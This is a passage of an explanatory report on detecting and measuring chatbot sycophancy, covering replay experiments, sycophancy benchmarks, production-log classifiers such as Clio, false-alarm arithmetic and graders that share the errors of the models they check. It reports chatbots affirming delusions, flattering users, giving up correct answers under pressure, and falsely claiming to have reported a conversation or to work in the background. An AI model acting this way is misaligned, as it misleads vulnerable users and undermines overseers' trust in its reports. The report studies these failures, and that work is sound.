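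Logs should also record the model version with each reply. The study's table lists models for 11 of the 19 users, and all 11 had used more than one. Their histories spanned 346 to 1,006 days. If the model changes mid-conversation, the new one receives the old one's replies in its input and may continue a delusion that it would not have started. A tag such as "gpt-4o" would not reveal every such change.

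OpenAI should have kept Brooks's complaints to support with the transcript of his conversation. The complaints described the harm, the transcript contained the evidence, and, if Adler is right, OpenAI had classifiers that could have confirmed the pattern. A support worker who saw all of this together would have had much less reason to suggest changing the personalisation settings.

### Selection, missing data and cause

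The people in these studies are far from typical users. They believed that a chatbot had harmed them and were willing to share very private conversations, and many came through a support group or had already appeared in the press. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Such cases may be rare. Michigan Public (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that in a given week about 7 in every 10,000 people using ChatGPT may be showing signs of psychosis or mania. The two bodies of evidence may also overlap, since the researchers thank Brooks for helping connect them with participants.

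Chatbots affirmed these users in 65% of messages, but the study has no comparison group of people who came to no harm, so nobody can tell whether that rate is unusual. The sample is also lopsided, with one person supplying 31% of all the messages and five others supplying a single conversation each.

The transcripts don't prove that a chatbot caused anyone's delusions. The researchers had no official diagnoses or medical outcomes. Someone who is already becoming delusional may use a chatbot more and steer it towards the delusion, and the log would look much the same as if the chatbot had caused it. Psychiatric researchers interviewed by Columbia Magazine say they have no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect that the people affected were already close to serious illness. Brooks had no psychiatric history, which counts somewhat against that explanation in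 his case, but people can be vulnerable without a diagnosis.

Journalists had investigated and corroborated some of the events described in the logs. For a companion study, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had been through such episodes, many of them from the same group, and their accounts matched their logs. Some findings do not depend on what caused the illness. ChatGPT's claims to have reported Brooks's conversation, for example, were false regardless of why he believed in his discovery.

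Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers and public health authorities, including data on worrying conversations that led to no reported harm. A comparison group would need those conversations, and volunteers who come forward because they were harmed cannot supply them.

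## Controlled experiments: how to tell sycophancy from justified agreement

A comparison group would help show whether chatbots affirm harmed users unusually often, but not whether any particular affirmation was justified. An honest chatbot will often agree with users because they are often right. In the invented mortgage case, the customer says that she badly wants the house, and the bank's chatbot recommends the loan. If it would have recommended the loan to anyone with her income, the advice may have been bad, but it was not sycophantic. To tell whether it was, a reviewer needs to know what the chatbot would have answered if she had not said she wanted the house.

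### Changing one thing at a time

Experimenters put the same question to a model in versions that differ in only one respect, such as the opinion the user states, the identity the user claims, or an objection the user makes after the first answer. For a stated opinion, the effect is

P(endorse | user favours it) − P(endorse | neutral wording),

where each P is the probability that the model endorses the plan or claim, estimated from many runs.

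Suppose the bank replays the customer's conversation 200 times as logged and 200 times without the sentence about wanting the house. (These figures are invented too.) The chatbot recommends the loan in 150 of the logged runs and 90 of the neutral ones, so the effect is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance if the bank repeated the experiment, is

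√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.047.

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.39. This is well above zero, so her wish almost certainly made a recommendation more likely.

One replay of each version would not have been enough. The bank would have had only a 41% chance (0.75 × 0.55) of seeing a recommendation with the wish and none without it, and an 11% chance of seeing the reverse. Otherwise the two answers would have matched. Turning off the randomness doesn't help. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that if a model gives way in 20% of runs, its most likely answer is still to stand firm, so a single run that always picks the most likely token would show a rate of 0%. They ran each item 20 times.

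Even with 400 runs, the experiment is much better evidence of a fault in the system than of what caused the customer's own answer. Without the wish, the chatbot would still have recommended the loan in 90 of 200 conversations. If mentioning the wish never stopped the chatbot from recommending the loan, it accounts for 60 of the 150 recommendations, so there is a 40% chance that it caused the one she received.

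The neutral version must leave out the user's wish but keep every fact. If the deleted sentence had also mentioned a large deposit, the chatbot would have had a good reason to change its answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the chatbot shifts towards it, and the shift reduces accuracy or independent judgement.

A user's opinion can itself be evidence, particularly if the user is an expert. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026) describes a definition that allows for this by counting only the shift beyond what a rational agent would make on the same evidence. Suppose a model is undecided between two answers, and users who state an opinion on such questions are right 60% of the time. Raising its confidence in the user's answer from 50% to 60% would be reasonable, so a rise to 90% would overshoot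 by 30 points. Applying this definition requires a judgement of how reliable the user is, and a chat log rarely contains enough information to make one.

### Answers that change when the user objects

Questions with known answers avoid some of this difficulty. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues published a simple test in which the model answers correctly, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the experimenter records whether the model abandons its answer. The models from that time are obsolete, but researchers still use the test, as in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026). Sharma and colleagues also studied a set of Anthropic's preference data and found, according to Yao and colleagues' summary, that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

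In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions, with objections ranging from plain contradiction to a fabricated citation. They reported sycophancy in 58.2% of cases. This total includes the 43.5% of all cases in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. Only 14.7% were changes from right to wrong, which they call regressive sycophancy. A company that used the overall rate in its audits would record about three justified corrections as sycophancy for every real failure. Yang and colleagues, who used the same benchmark to study training stages, sensibly counted only the regressive changes.

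A model that corrects a mistake only because someone objected may be giving way to pressure, just as it does when it abandons a right answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that this depends on how much the model can write. When the model could not finish its reasoning, giving way and self-correction behaved like two results of a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one also suppressed the other. When it had room to reason, the two were no longer linked in this way, and self-correction became the larger effect. The paper recommends reporting both rates. For example, if a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, and objections make it abandon 8 of those but correct 10 of the wrong ones, its total rises to 82.

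Small differences in wording can also produce a false result. SycEval compared objections made before the model answered with objections made afterwards, and attributed the difference to timing. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, among the milder objections, only the early version named a specific alternative answer ("I think the answer is X"). They added a late version that also named one. Models followed the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the objection named an answer. When both the early and late versions named one, the timing effect reversed in three of five tests.

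Moving an instruction about the format of the reply from the objection to the original question, on the same 36 items, raised the rate of giving way by 19.0 points for one small model and lowered it by 7.8 points for another. The two instructions were worded differently, and these models are much smaller than the ones commercial chatbots use. Still, a reviewer who rewrites a logged message to make it "neutral" could easily change more than the user's opinion.

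The type of pressure also matters. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), objections with no content flipped the answers to 0.8% of eligible questions for Gemma-2-9B and 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma and Mistral-7B, these objections had the least effect of the four kinds of pressure tested, so a replay that used only "Are you sure?" could have made either model look safer than it was.

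Comparisons are just as necessary when a company tests a fix for sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examined a method that adjusts a model's internal activity to make it less agreeable. The method passed a test in which users made only one kind of claim, but a test with claims on both sides showed that the adjusted model had also become less likely to agree with correct statements.

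### Advice without a correct answer

Some questions, such as whether a user should have apologised to his sister, have no reference answer. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025, therefore compared 11 models' replies with human answers. It defined social sycophancy as excessively preserving a user's "face", a sociological term for a person's desired self-image. An automated grader judged whether each reply validated the user's feelings, avoided clear guidance, or accepted the user's framing of the problem. A model's score is its rate of these behaviours minus the human rate on the same questions.

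On 3,027 general requests for advice, models validated the user in 72% of replies, while people did so in 22%, which gives a score of 0.50. Models avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and left the user's framing unchallenged in 88%, compared with 60% for people.

Human answers may not be the right standard. Strangers answering questions online can be curt, and 22% may be too little sympathy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal behaviour is an open question and leave the choice of baseline to the reader. That choice can change the score considerably. One of their datasets consists of statements with unfounded assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and has no human answers. Models accepted the assumption in 86% of cases. The score is 0.36 with the researchers' chosen baseline of 50%, but 0.86 with a baseline of 0%,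 which would suit a reader who thinks a model should always question such assumptions.

They also designed a test that needs no human rate for comparison. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where readers had sided with the poster. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent values should side with only one of the two narrators, but on average the models told both that they were not in the wrong in 48% of pairs. A model that chose verdicts at random would do this in 25% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than that, at 15%, and Llama-3-8B did much worse, at 68%. One weakness is that the models had to choose between two verdicts and could not answer that nobody was at fault. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang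 extended the test to DeepSeek R1, which reasons in text before answering, and found less of this behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues, an overlapping team whose study appeared in Science in March 2026, measured how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general advice questions, people did so in 39% of cases. Cheng and colleagues write that models did so "49% more often than humans", meaning percentage points. The Decoder gives the range as 38 to 55 points above the human rate, so a typical model endorsed the user's action almost nine times in ten. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, models endorsed the action in 51% of cases.

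These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position. On the general advice questions, the median model took a position in only 885 of 3,027 replies, so "nine times in ten" applies only to those replies. The human rate of 0% on the Reddit posts results from how the researchers selected the posts. The researchers found their results robust when they checked them against judgements from paid online workers, but both largely reflect American norms.

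The same study is the best evidence that such replies affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In a third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic replies rated themselves 25 to 62% more "in the right" and were 10 to 28% less willing to make amends. The effects were smallest in the live conversations, which are closest to ordinary use. A warm or machine-like tone made no significant difference to either judgement.

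None of the three experiments had a neutral condition; the researchers explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Without one, part of the gap may come from the critical replies, which could have made people less sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side, and two of its studies also included one that argued back. That design better isolates the effect of affirmation. In a replay, a reviewer also has to decide in advance whether a noncommittal answer counts as an endorsement.

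### Long conversations with recent models

Most of these tests end after one or two replies. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a confidently mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns and never conceded. The targets included four commercial models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 questions with a false assumption, these models endorsed the falsehood within five turns in 25 to 51% of conversations, depending on the model, and within 25 turns in 65 to 97%. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most resistant and Gemini 3.1 Pro the least. On 100 questions built on a stereotype, the rates were 0 to 41% within five turns and 20 to 62% within 25.

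Tang and colleagues separately counted conversations in which the model failed to give the correct position in its first reply, since a model that never had the right answer cannot abandon it under pressure. These conversations made up 2 to 8% of the false-assumption cases for the four commercial models. The totals above include them, but they account for little of the rise.

In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal and held to this for several turns before giving in at turn 12. Its reasoning trace, the working text that some models produce before the reply, described agreement as a lie and included a plan for a corrective note, but the reply omitted the note. Across the models with readable traces, the trace still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the analysed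 cases where the model gave in. Such a trace may not accurately show how the model reached its answer, but it makes simple ignorance a much less likely explanation. Reviewers can use this evidence only if the log includes the trace.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) aimed for more natural conversations than a 25-turn argument about traffic lights, which few real users would have. It used 500 scenarios, each with five user messages and five replies. For example, a simulated user might ask for help with a complaint against a colleague and press the chatbot to say that a missed deadline was deliberate. *FIGS* tested eight models, all current in September 2026. With an ordinary system prompt, the share of sycophancy scenarios with at least one failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. In 94% of cases the failure came after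 the first reply.

These results don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. The researchers wrote two candidates for each scenario and, if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, kept that one. This makes the test harder for every model, and probably a little unfair to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was also one of the eight models tested.

A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced Gemini's rate from 64.4% to 7.4%, but it also made the replies colder. Gemini ignored or distorted what users had said about their feelings and circumstances in 41.8% of a separate set of scenarios, up from 5.5%. A more balanced prompt avoided most of this effect, but the researchers had tuned it using their own scoring rules.

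### Which conversations count as failures

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and surveyed 106 experts. About 94% of the experts agreed that it is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. Most counted siding with a user's claims as sycophancy, even when the model does it subtly through its choice of evidence. For behaviour directed at the user personally, they reliably recognised only open flattery and unwarranted praise, and were divided on softened feedback and avoided criticism.

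The table applies three common definitions to five invented log entries.

| What the chatbot does | Gives up a correct answer | Praises weak work | Approves of bad conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraws a correct drug dose after the user objects | Yes | No | No |
| Corrects its own wrong sum after the user objects | No | No | No |
| Calls a clumsy short story masterful, but lists its plot holes | No | Yes | No |
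| Tells a man who read his sister's diary that he was being caring | No | No | Yes |
| Says the quarrel sounds painful, then advises him to apologise | No | No | No |

Each definition identifies exactly one failure, a different one each time. SycEval's overall rate would also include the corrected sum, and ELEPHANT's validation grader would probably flag the sympathetic opening of the last reply.

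Pulipaka and colleagues tested that last possibility. They wrote 50 pairs of equally warm replies, in which one reply reached a sound conclusion and the other simply endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's validation grader flagged all of the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones. This is a good reason not to treat every flagged reply as a failure. It weakens ELEPHANT's own findings less, because they compare models' rates with people's rather than judging individual replies. Pulipaka and colleagues were also comparing a rival benchmark with their own, using their own grader as the standard, and they concede that the grader's scores are not ground truth.

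Other rules matter just as much. A grader in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) puts evasive replies in a separate category, while ELEPHANT may count the same evasion as sycophantic indirectness. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) labels exaggerated praise of the user as sycophantic whether or not the user's claim is correct, and does not try to separate out deserved praise.

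A model can do well on one sycophancy test and badly on another. Syco-bench has separate tests for behaviours such as taking sides, mirroring the user and accepting delusions, and *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations between them below 0.3. Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least in ELEPHANT. Part of that difference may come from the model versions, since SycEval used Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT used Gemini 1.5 Flash. An incident record that gives a sycophancy rate should include the definition, the grader's instructions and the exact model, so that readers can compare it with other rates.

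### What a log must hold for replay

To repeat any of these comparisons on a real conversation, a reviewer has to reconstruct the model's full input. The log would need at least the following.

| Record | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Versions sold under one name can differ in how readily they agree |
| Full context, word for word and in order | Most failures in long tests came after the first reply, and moving one instruction can change the result |
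| System prompt | An instruction to put accuracy first removed most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures |
| Memory, as it stood at that moment | The user's wish may survive there after the reviewer deletes it from the conversation |
| Retrieved material, such as web pages or files | A document may have justified the agreement, and the live page may since have changed |
| Sampling settings and limits on reply length | They affect how often the model gives way and whether it has room to correct itself |

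The full context means the text the model received, which can be shorter than the conversation on the user's screen. In some tests on small models, Tang and colleagues gave the model only the ten most recent turns because it could not take more. If a commercial chatbot similarly drops or summarises old messages, replaying the complete transcript would give the model information it lacked at the time.

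In a long conversation, if the reviewer deletes the user's opinion from the first message, the chatbot may answer differently, and the user's logged second message may no longer make sense. The reviewer can keep the history fixed and regenerate only the final reply. This tests the last message fairly, but any flattery in the earlier replies remains in the input. The reviewer can instead rerun the whole conversation with a simulated user, but the simulated user's behaviour then affects the result. Pulipaka and colleagues got stable sycophancy rates with three simulators, but Tang and colleagues found that the rate of collapse depended on how capable and adaptable the simulated user was. It would be prudent to do both kinds of replay and report them separately.

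Once the provider has retired a model, a reviewer without a copy can rerun the old conversation only on its successor, which shows only how the successor behaves. Suppose the mortgage chatbot's replacement recommends the loan in 50% of runs that include the customer's wish and 45% of runs that omit it. The effect is now 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 200 runs of each version, and the bank might wrongly conclude that the customer's complaint had no basis.

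The bank could instead compare old logs from customers who expressed a strong wish with logs from those who didn't. This works even if the model is no longer available, but the two groups may also differ in income, the houses they wanted and much else, so the comparison is considerably weaker evidence than a replay. That gives providers another reason to preserve old model versions.

An unannounced change is worse in one respect, because the replay still runs and produces a plausible number. If the bank runs the logged version on Monday and the neutral version on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight, the difference between the two sets of runs will reflect both the wish and the update. Alternating the two versions within the same hour largely avoids this. Repeating a fixed set of test questions every day would also help reveal that something had changed, though not what.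 Neither precaution can recover the model the customer used months earlier.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues used the version of GPT-4o dated 20 November 2024, which predates the one OpenAI withdrew. Without that date, a reader could easily mistake their GPT-4o scores for evidence about the withdrawn update. Even so, they caution that they cannot guarantee that others can reproduce their results on commercial models.

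The log should also record the version of the automated grader. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated SycEval's strongest objection on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna and had two graders mark the same answers. GPT-4o counted 93 sycophantic changes and Gemini 3.8 Flash counted 40. The researchers then read 20 of Gemini's 40 cases, which their own grader had cleared. In nine, the model had rightly corrected a mistake, and in the other eleven it had kept a correct answer that Gemini had marked as wrong. If a company changed its grader between two audits, it could report that sycophancy had fallen by more than half even though the chatbot's answers were the same.

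## Searching production logs: classifiers, sampling and error rates

To learn how often a chatbot flatters people in ordinary use, the provider has to search its production logs, the stored conversations of real users. Staff can read a tiny fraction of these, so providers use automated classifiers much like the graders in the experiments. But experimenters mostly choose cases likely to provoke a failure, whereas most real conversations are harmless. A classifier that does well in an experiment may therefore raise mostly false alarms on real conversations.

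A search normally begins with a sample of conversations, either random or from one topic or period, and a classifier labels each one. Software may also group similar conversations into clusters, which helps staff notice patterns they had not thought to look for. The provider then calculates rates from the labels, and people read some of the conversations to check that the labels are right.

### How Clio finds patterns

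*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude without staff reading them. If a user asked whether her boyfriend's slow replies meant he was losing interest, Clio would process the conversation in five steps.

1. A language model writes short answers to set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Here it might write "asks for help interpreting a partner's messages".
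2. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means uses these to sort the conversations into clusters.
3. A language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. The software discards clusters with too few users or conversations. A model then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that still contain private information.
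5. The software arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse on a map and colour by other features, such as conversation length.

Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since described a way to extract private information from such summaries.

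The results depend heavily on the question in the first step. If it concerns only what the user wanted, flattering and honest replies about slow boyfriends end up in the same cluster. To find sycophancy, the provider also has to ask about the chatbot's conduct. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, they found many accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its existing safety classifiers and found that they flagged harmless CV advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. However,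 it compared the classifiers' results with another model's scores, so a mismatch could mean that either was wrong.

Anthropic has since opened this kind of analysis to outsiders. Its *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR used a tool called Anthropic Insights. Each group chose its own questions and studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026.

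OpenAI instead had reasoning models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong, and group the results by theme (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

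This method works well for finding failures that annoy people, but poorly for finding flattery. Sheahan reports that the models also flagged some failures that users apparently had not noticed, but the search was still limited to conversations in which users had become unhappy. Flattery is likely to improve a user's mood, for example when a chatbot tells them that they have made a brilliant discovery.

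### Rates from real conversations

The largest published study of this kind is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, who sampled 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or important decisions. Sycophancy is one way this can happen. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe on each type of distortion.

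Severe potential for distorted beliefs, which includes confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism in the moderate and severe cases, and most of these conversations escalated. In one cluster, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" about users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them.

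Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of traffic. A provider's overall rate could therefore fall simply because more programmers started using the product.

The 0.076% figure is less certain than it looks. Opus gave the severe rating to about 1% of the conversations that reached it, and a 1% false-alarm rate on harmless conversations would produce nearly the same total with no real cases. To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these labels exactly and came within one level on 96%. But even if Opus gave no false severe ratings in those 50 conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%. The detail in the cluster summaries makes it very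 likely that many cases were real, though Opus also wrote the descriptions on which the summaries were based. Other errors would make the figure too low, since the screening model removed about 12% of moderate and severe cases in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not high-precision estimates.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. These came from a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, reduced to one per user. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those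 about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. About one user in six pushed back, so the overall rate should be slightly above 10%, rather than the 9% given. Anthropic may have calculated the figures on slightly different sets of conversations.

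OpenAI's best-known estimates measure the condition of its users rather than the behaviour of its models. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports them both per weekly user and per message, and the two rates differ considerably.

| What the provider counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs (Claude) | All conversations | 0.076% |
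| Sycophancy (Claude) | Conversations seeking personal guidance | 9% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (ChatGPT) | Weekly users | 0.07% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (ChatGPT) | Messages | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (ChatGPT) | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| Heightened emotional attachment (ChatGPT) | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| Heightened emotional attachment (ChatGPT) | Messages | 0.03% |

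ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be over half a million people. OpenAI published only relative changes for ChatGPT's own failures in real traffic. It estimated that the October 2025 update had reduced undesirable replies by about 65% in difficult mental health conversations and 80% in conversations involving emotional reliance. Readers can't tell from this how many such replies remained, because a 65% cut leaves 3.5% of replies if the rate was 10% before, but 0.35% if it was 1%.

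The two Anthropic figures are compatible, although one is more than a hundred times the other. The 9% rate applies only to guidance conversations, which were about 6% of the total, so it comes to roughly 0.5% of all conversations. A reply can also be sycophantic without severely distorting anyone's beliefs.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose a provider searches one million conversations, 0.1% of which contain a failure. Its classifier catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations.

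| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%. Harmless conversations outnumber failures 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among the failures. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

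If a reviewer needs ten minutes per conversation, reading every flagged conversation takes 1,815 hours, or about a year of one person's work. If a million conversations arrive every day and each reviewer reads for six hours, the provider needs about 300 reviewers. They would spend more than 90% of their time on harmless conversations, and the tedium could make them careless about the rest. They would also read thousands of private exchanges for no good reason.

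A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures. The right balance depends on the use. A provider looking for users in danger may accept eleven false alarms for every real case, but it shouldn't publish the number of flags as the number of incidents, because in this example that would overstate the failures elevenfold.

Flag counts are also a poor guide to trends. If the number of failures doubled to 2,000, the classifier would produce 11,780 flags, only 8% more. If the number of failures stayed the same but a new version of the classifier halved the false-alarm rate, flags would fall by 46%.

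A provider that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a standard formula, which in the terms used here is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The example gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct. However, the provider has to estimate the false-alarm rate from conversations people have labelled. If it estimates 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula gives 0.21%, about twice the true figure. If it estimates 1.1%, the result is negative. People would have to label about 38,000 harmless conversations to estimate this rate to within 0.1 percentage points. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) similarly finds that false alarms account for most of the error when violations are rare.

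Reading a random sample of the flags takes much less work than reading all of them. If people read 500 and find that 41 are correct, the provider can estimate that between about 630 and 1,150 of the flagged conversations contain real failures. This estimate does not include the 100 failures that the classifier missed.

Missed failures can be the larger problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automated judge that checked AI agents handling transactions. In one set of conversations, the judge reported no failures, although people had found some. A reported rate of zero from such a judge doesn't establish that failures are rare. If a judge catches a fifth of the failures and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% means that half the conversations contain a failure.

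### Agreement between graders and people

These calculations assume that people can identify which conversations are failures, but they often disagree about sycophancy. In a study of the effects of memory, Jain and colleagues had three people label each of 300 replies. Pairs of labellers agreed 75.2% of the time on average. GPT-4o matched the majority label 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63.

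A majority of three is more reliable than one person, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o was better than the people. Suppose each reply has a right answer and every rater independently gives it with probability *a*. Two raters then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which is 0.752 when *a* is about 0.855. A fourth, equally good rater would match the majority of the other three about 81% of the time, so GPT-4o did about as well as one more person would have.

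*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which used a model to rate 10,019 conversations, makes a stronger case for its grader. Two people labelling which considerations came up in a conversation agreed 72.9% of the time, while the model and a person agreed 79.0% of the time. One explanation is that the model was right about 93% of the time and the people about 84%, but this assumes that their mistakes are independent. If the same kind of polite agreement fools both people and the model, they will agree more often without being right more often.

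People agree more on whether a reply is sycophantic than on how sycophantic it is. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, the average kappa between raters was 0.58 for a yes-or-no verdict but only 0.21 on a five-point scale. This evidence is weak because the raters were not independent of the author, but it is a reason to be careful with severity scores in incident records. Pulipaka and colleagues found higher agreement between people on their sycophancy scores, with a kappa of 0.596, using a version of the statistic that gives partial credit for near misses.

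Extreme cases are easier to rate. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be either highly or only slightly sycophantic, and the average ratings were more than two standard deviations apart. Even experts disagree about difficult cases. When OpenAI had clinicians judge ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

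Agreement rates can be misleading when most conversations get the same label. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, the grader matched the main researcher's sycophancy labels in 94.7% of test conversations. But there were only 19 of them, and nearly all had the same label, so a grader that always gave that label would have scored about as well.

A grader's precision, the share of its flags that are right, also depends on how common failures are in the test. The sycophancy grader in *PersistBench* (2026) had a precision of 83% on 50 human-labelled replies. The published figures imply that 31 of the 50 were failures and that the grader wrongly flagged 5 of the other 19. With the same error rates on traffic where one reply in a thousand failed, about 0.3% of its flags would be right. Benchmark replies are harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the real figure would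 probably be higher, but still far below 83%.

### Graders that share the model's failings

Claude models did the grading in both Anthropic studies of Claude. If training has led all Claude models to treat a certain kind of warm endorsement as good advice, the model being studied will produce it and the grader will not flag it.

A judge model that makes the same error as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as right. There is good evidence of this problem on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same family.

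Using another company's model as the grader has limited benefit because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which compared pairs drawn from 15 open models, both models in a pair wrongly accepted 13.3% of false claims. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different types of automated judge tended to be wrong on the same cases, although some of this overlap may have come from disagreement among the human raters.

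The evidence on sycophancy itself is thinner. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) had models grade replies to questions about romantic relationships. GPT-5 Mini's scores were closer to human scores for its own replies than for Gemini 3 Flash's. The paper interprets this as GPT-5 Mini's bias towards itself, which is doubtful because closer agreement with people would normally count as better grading. Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate on its own replies than on GPT-5 Mini's.

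Shared mistakes matter most when a provider uses one grader to check another. Suppose a second grader examines the 10,890 flags in the invented example and confirms 90% of the real failures. If it confirms only 1% of the false alarms, 910 flags remain and 89% of them are right. But if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first grader and confirms half of the false alarms, 5,805 flags remain and only 14% are right. A provider that had tested each grader only separately could easily mistake the second result for the first.

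Disagreement between graders is still a useful signal. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tested AI tutors, two automated graders disagreed on 530 cases. The researchers read them all and judged 520 to be sycophantic. They also read 100 cases on which the graders had agreed, and found 10 in which both had missed sycophancy. They used their own definition, so other readers might have judged some cases differently. But the result suggests that people should read the cases on which graders disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree.

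### Ratings, complaints and random samples

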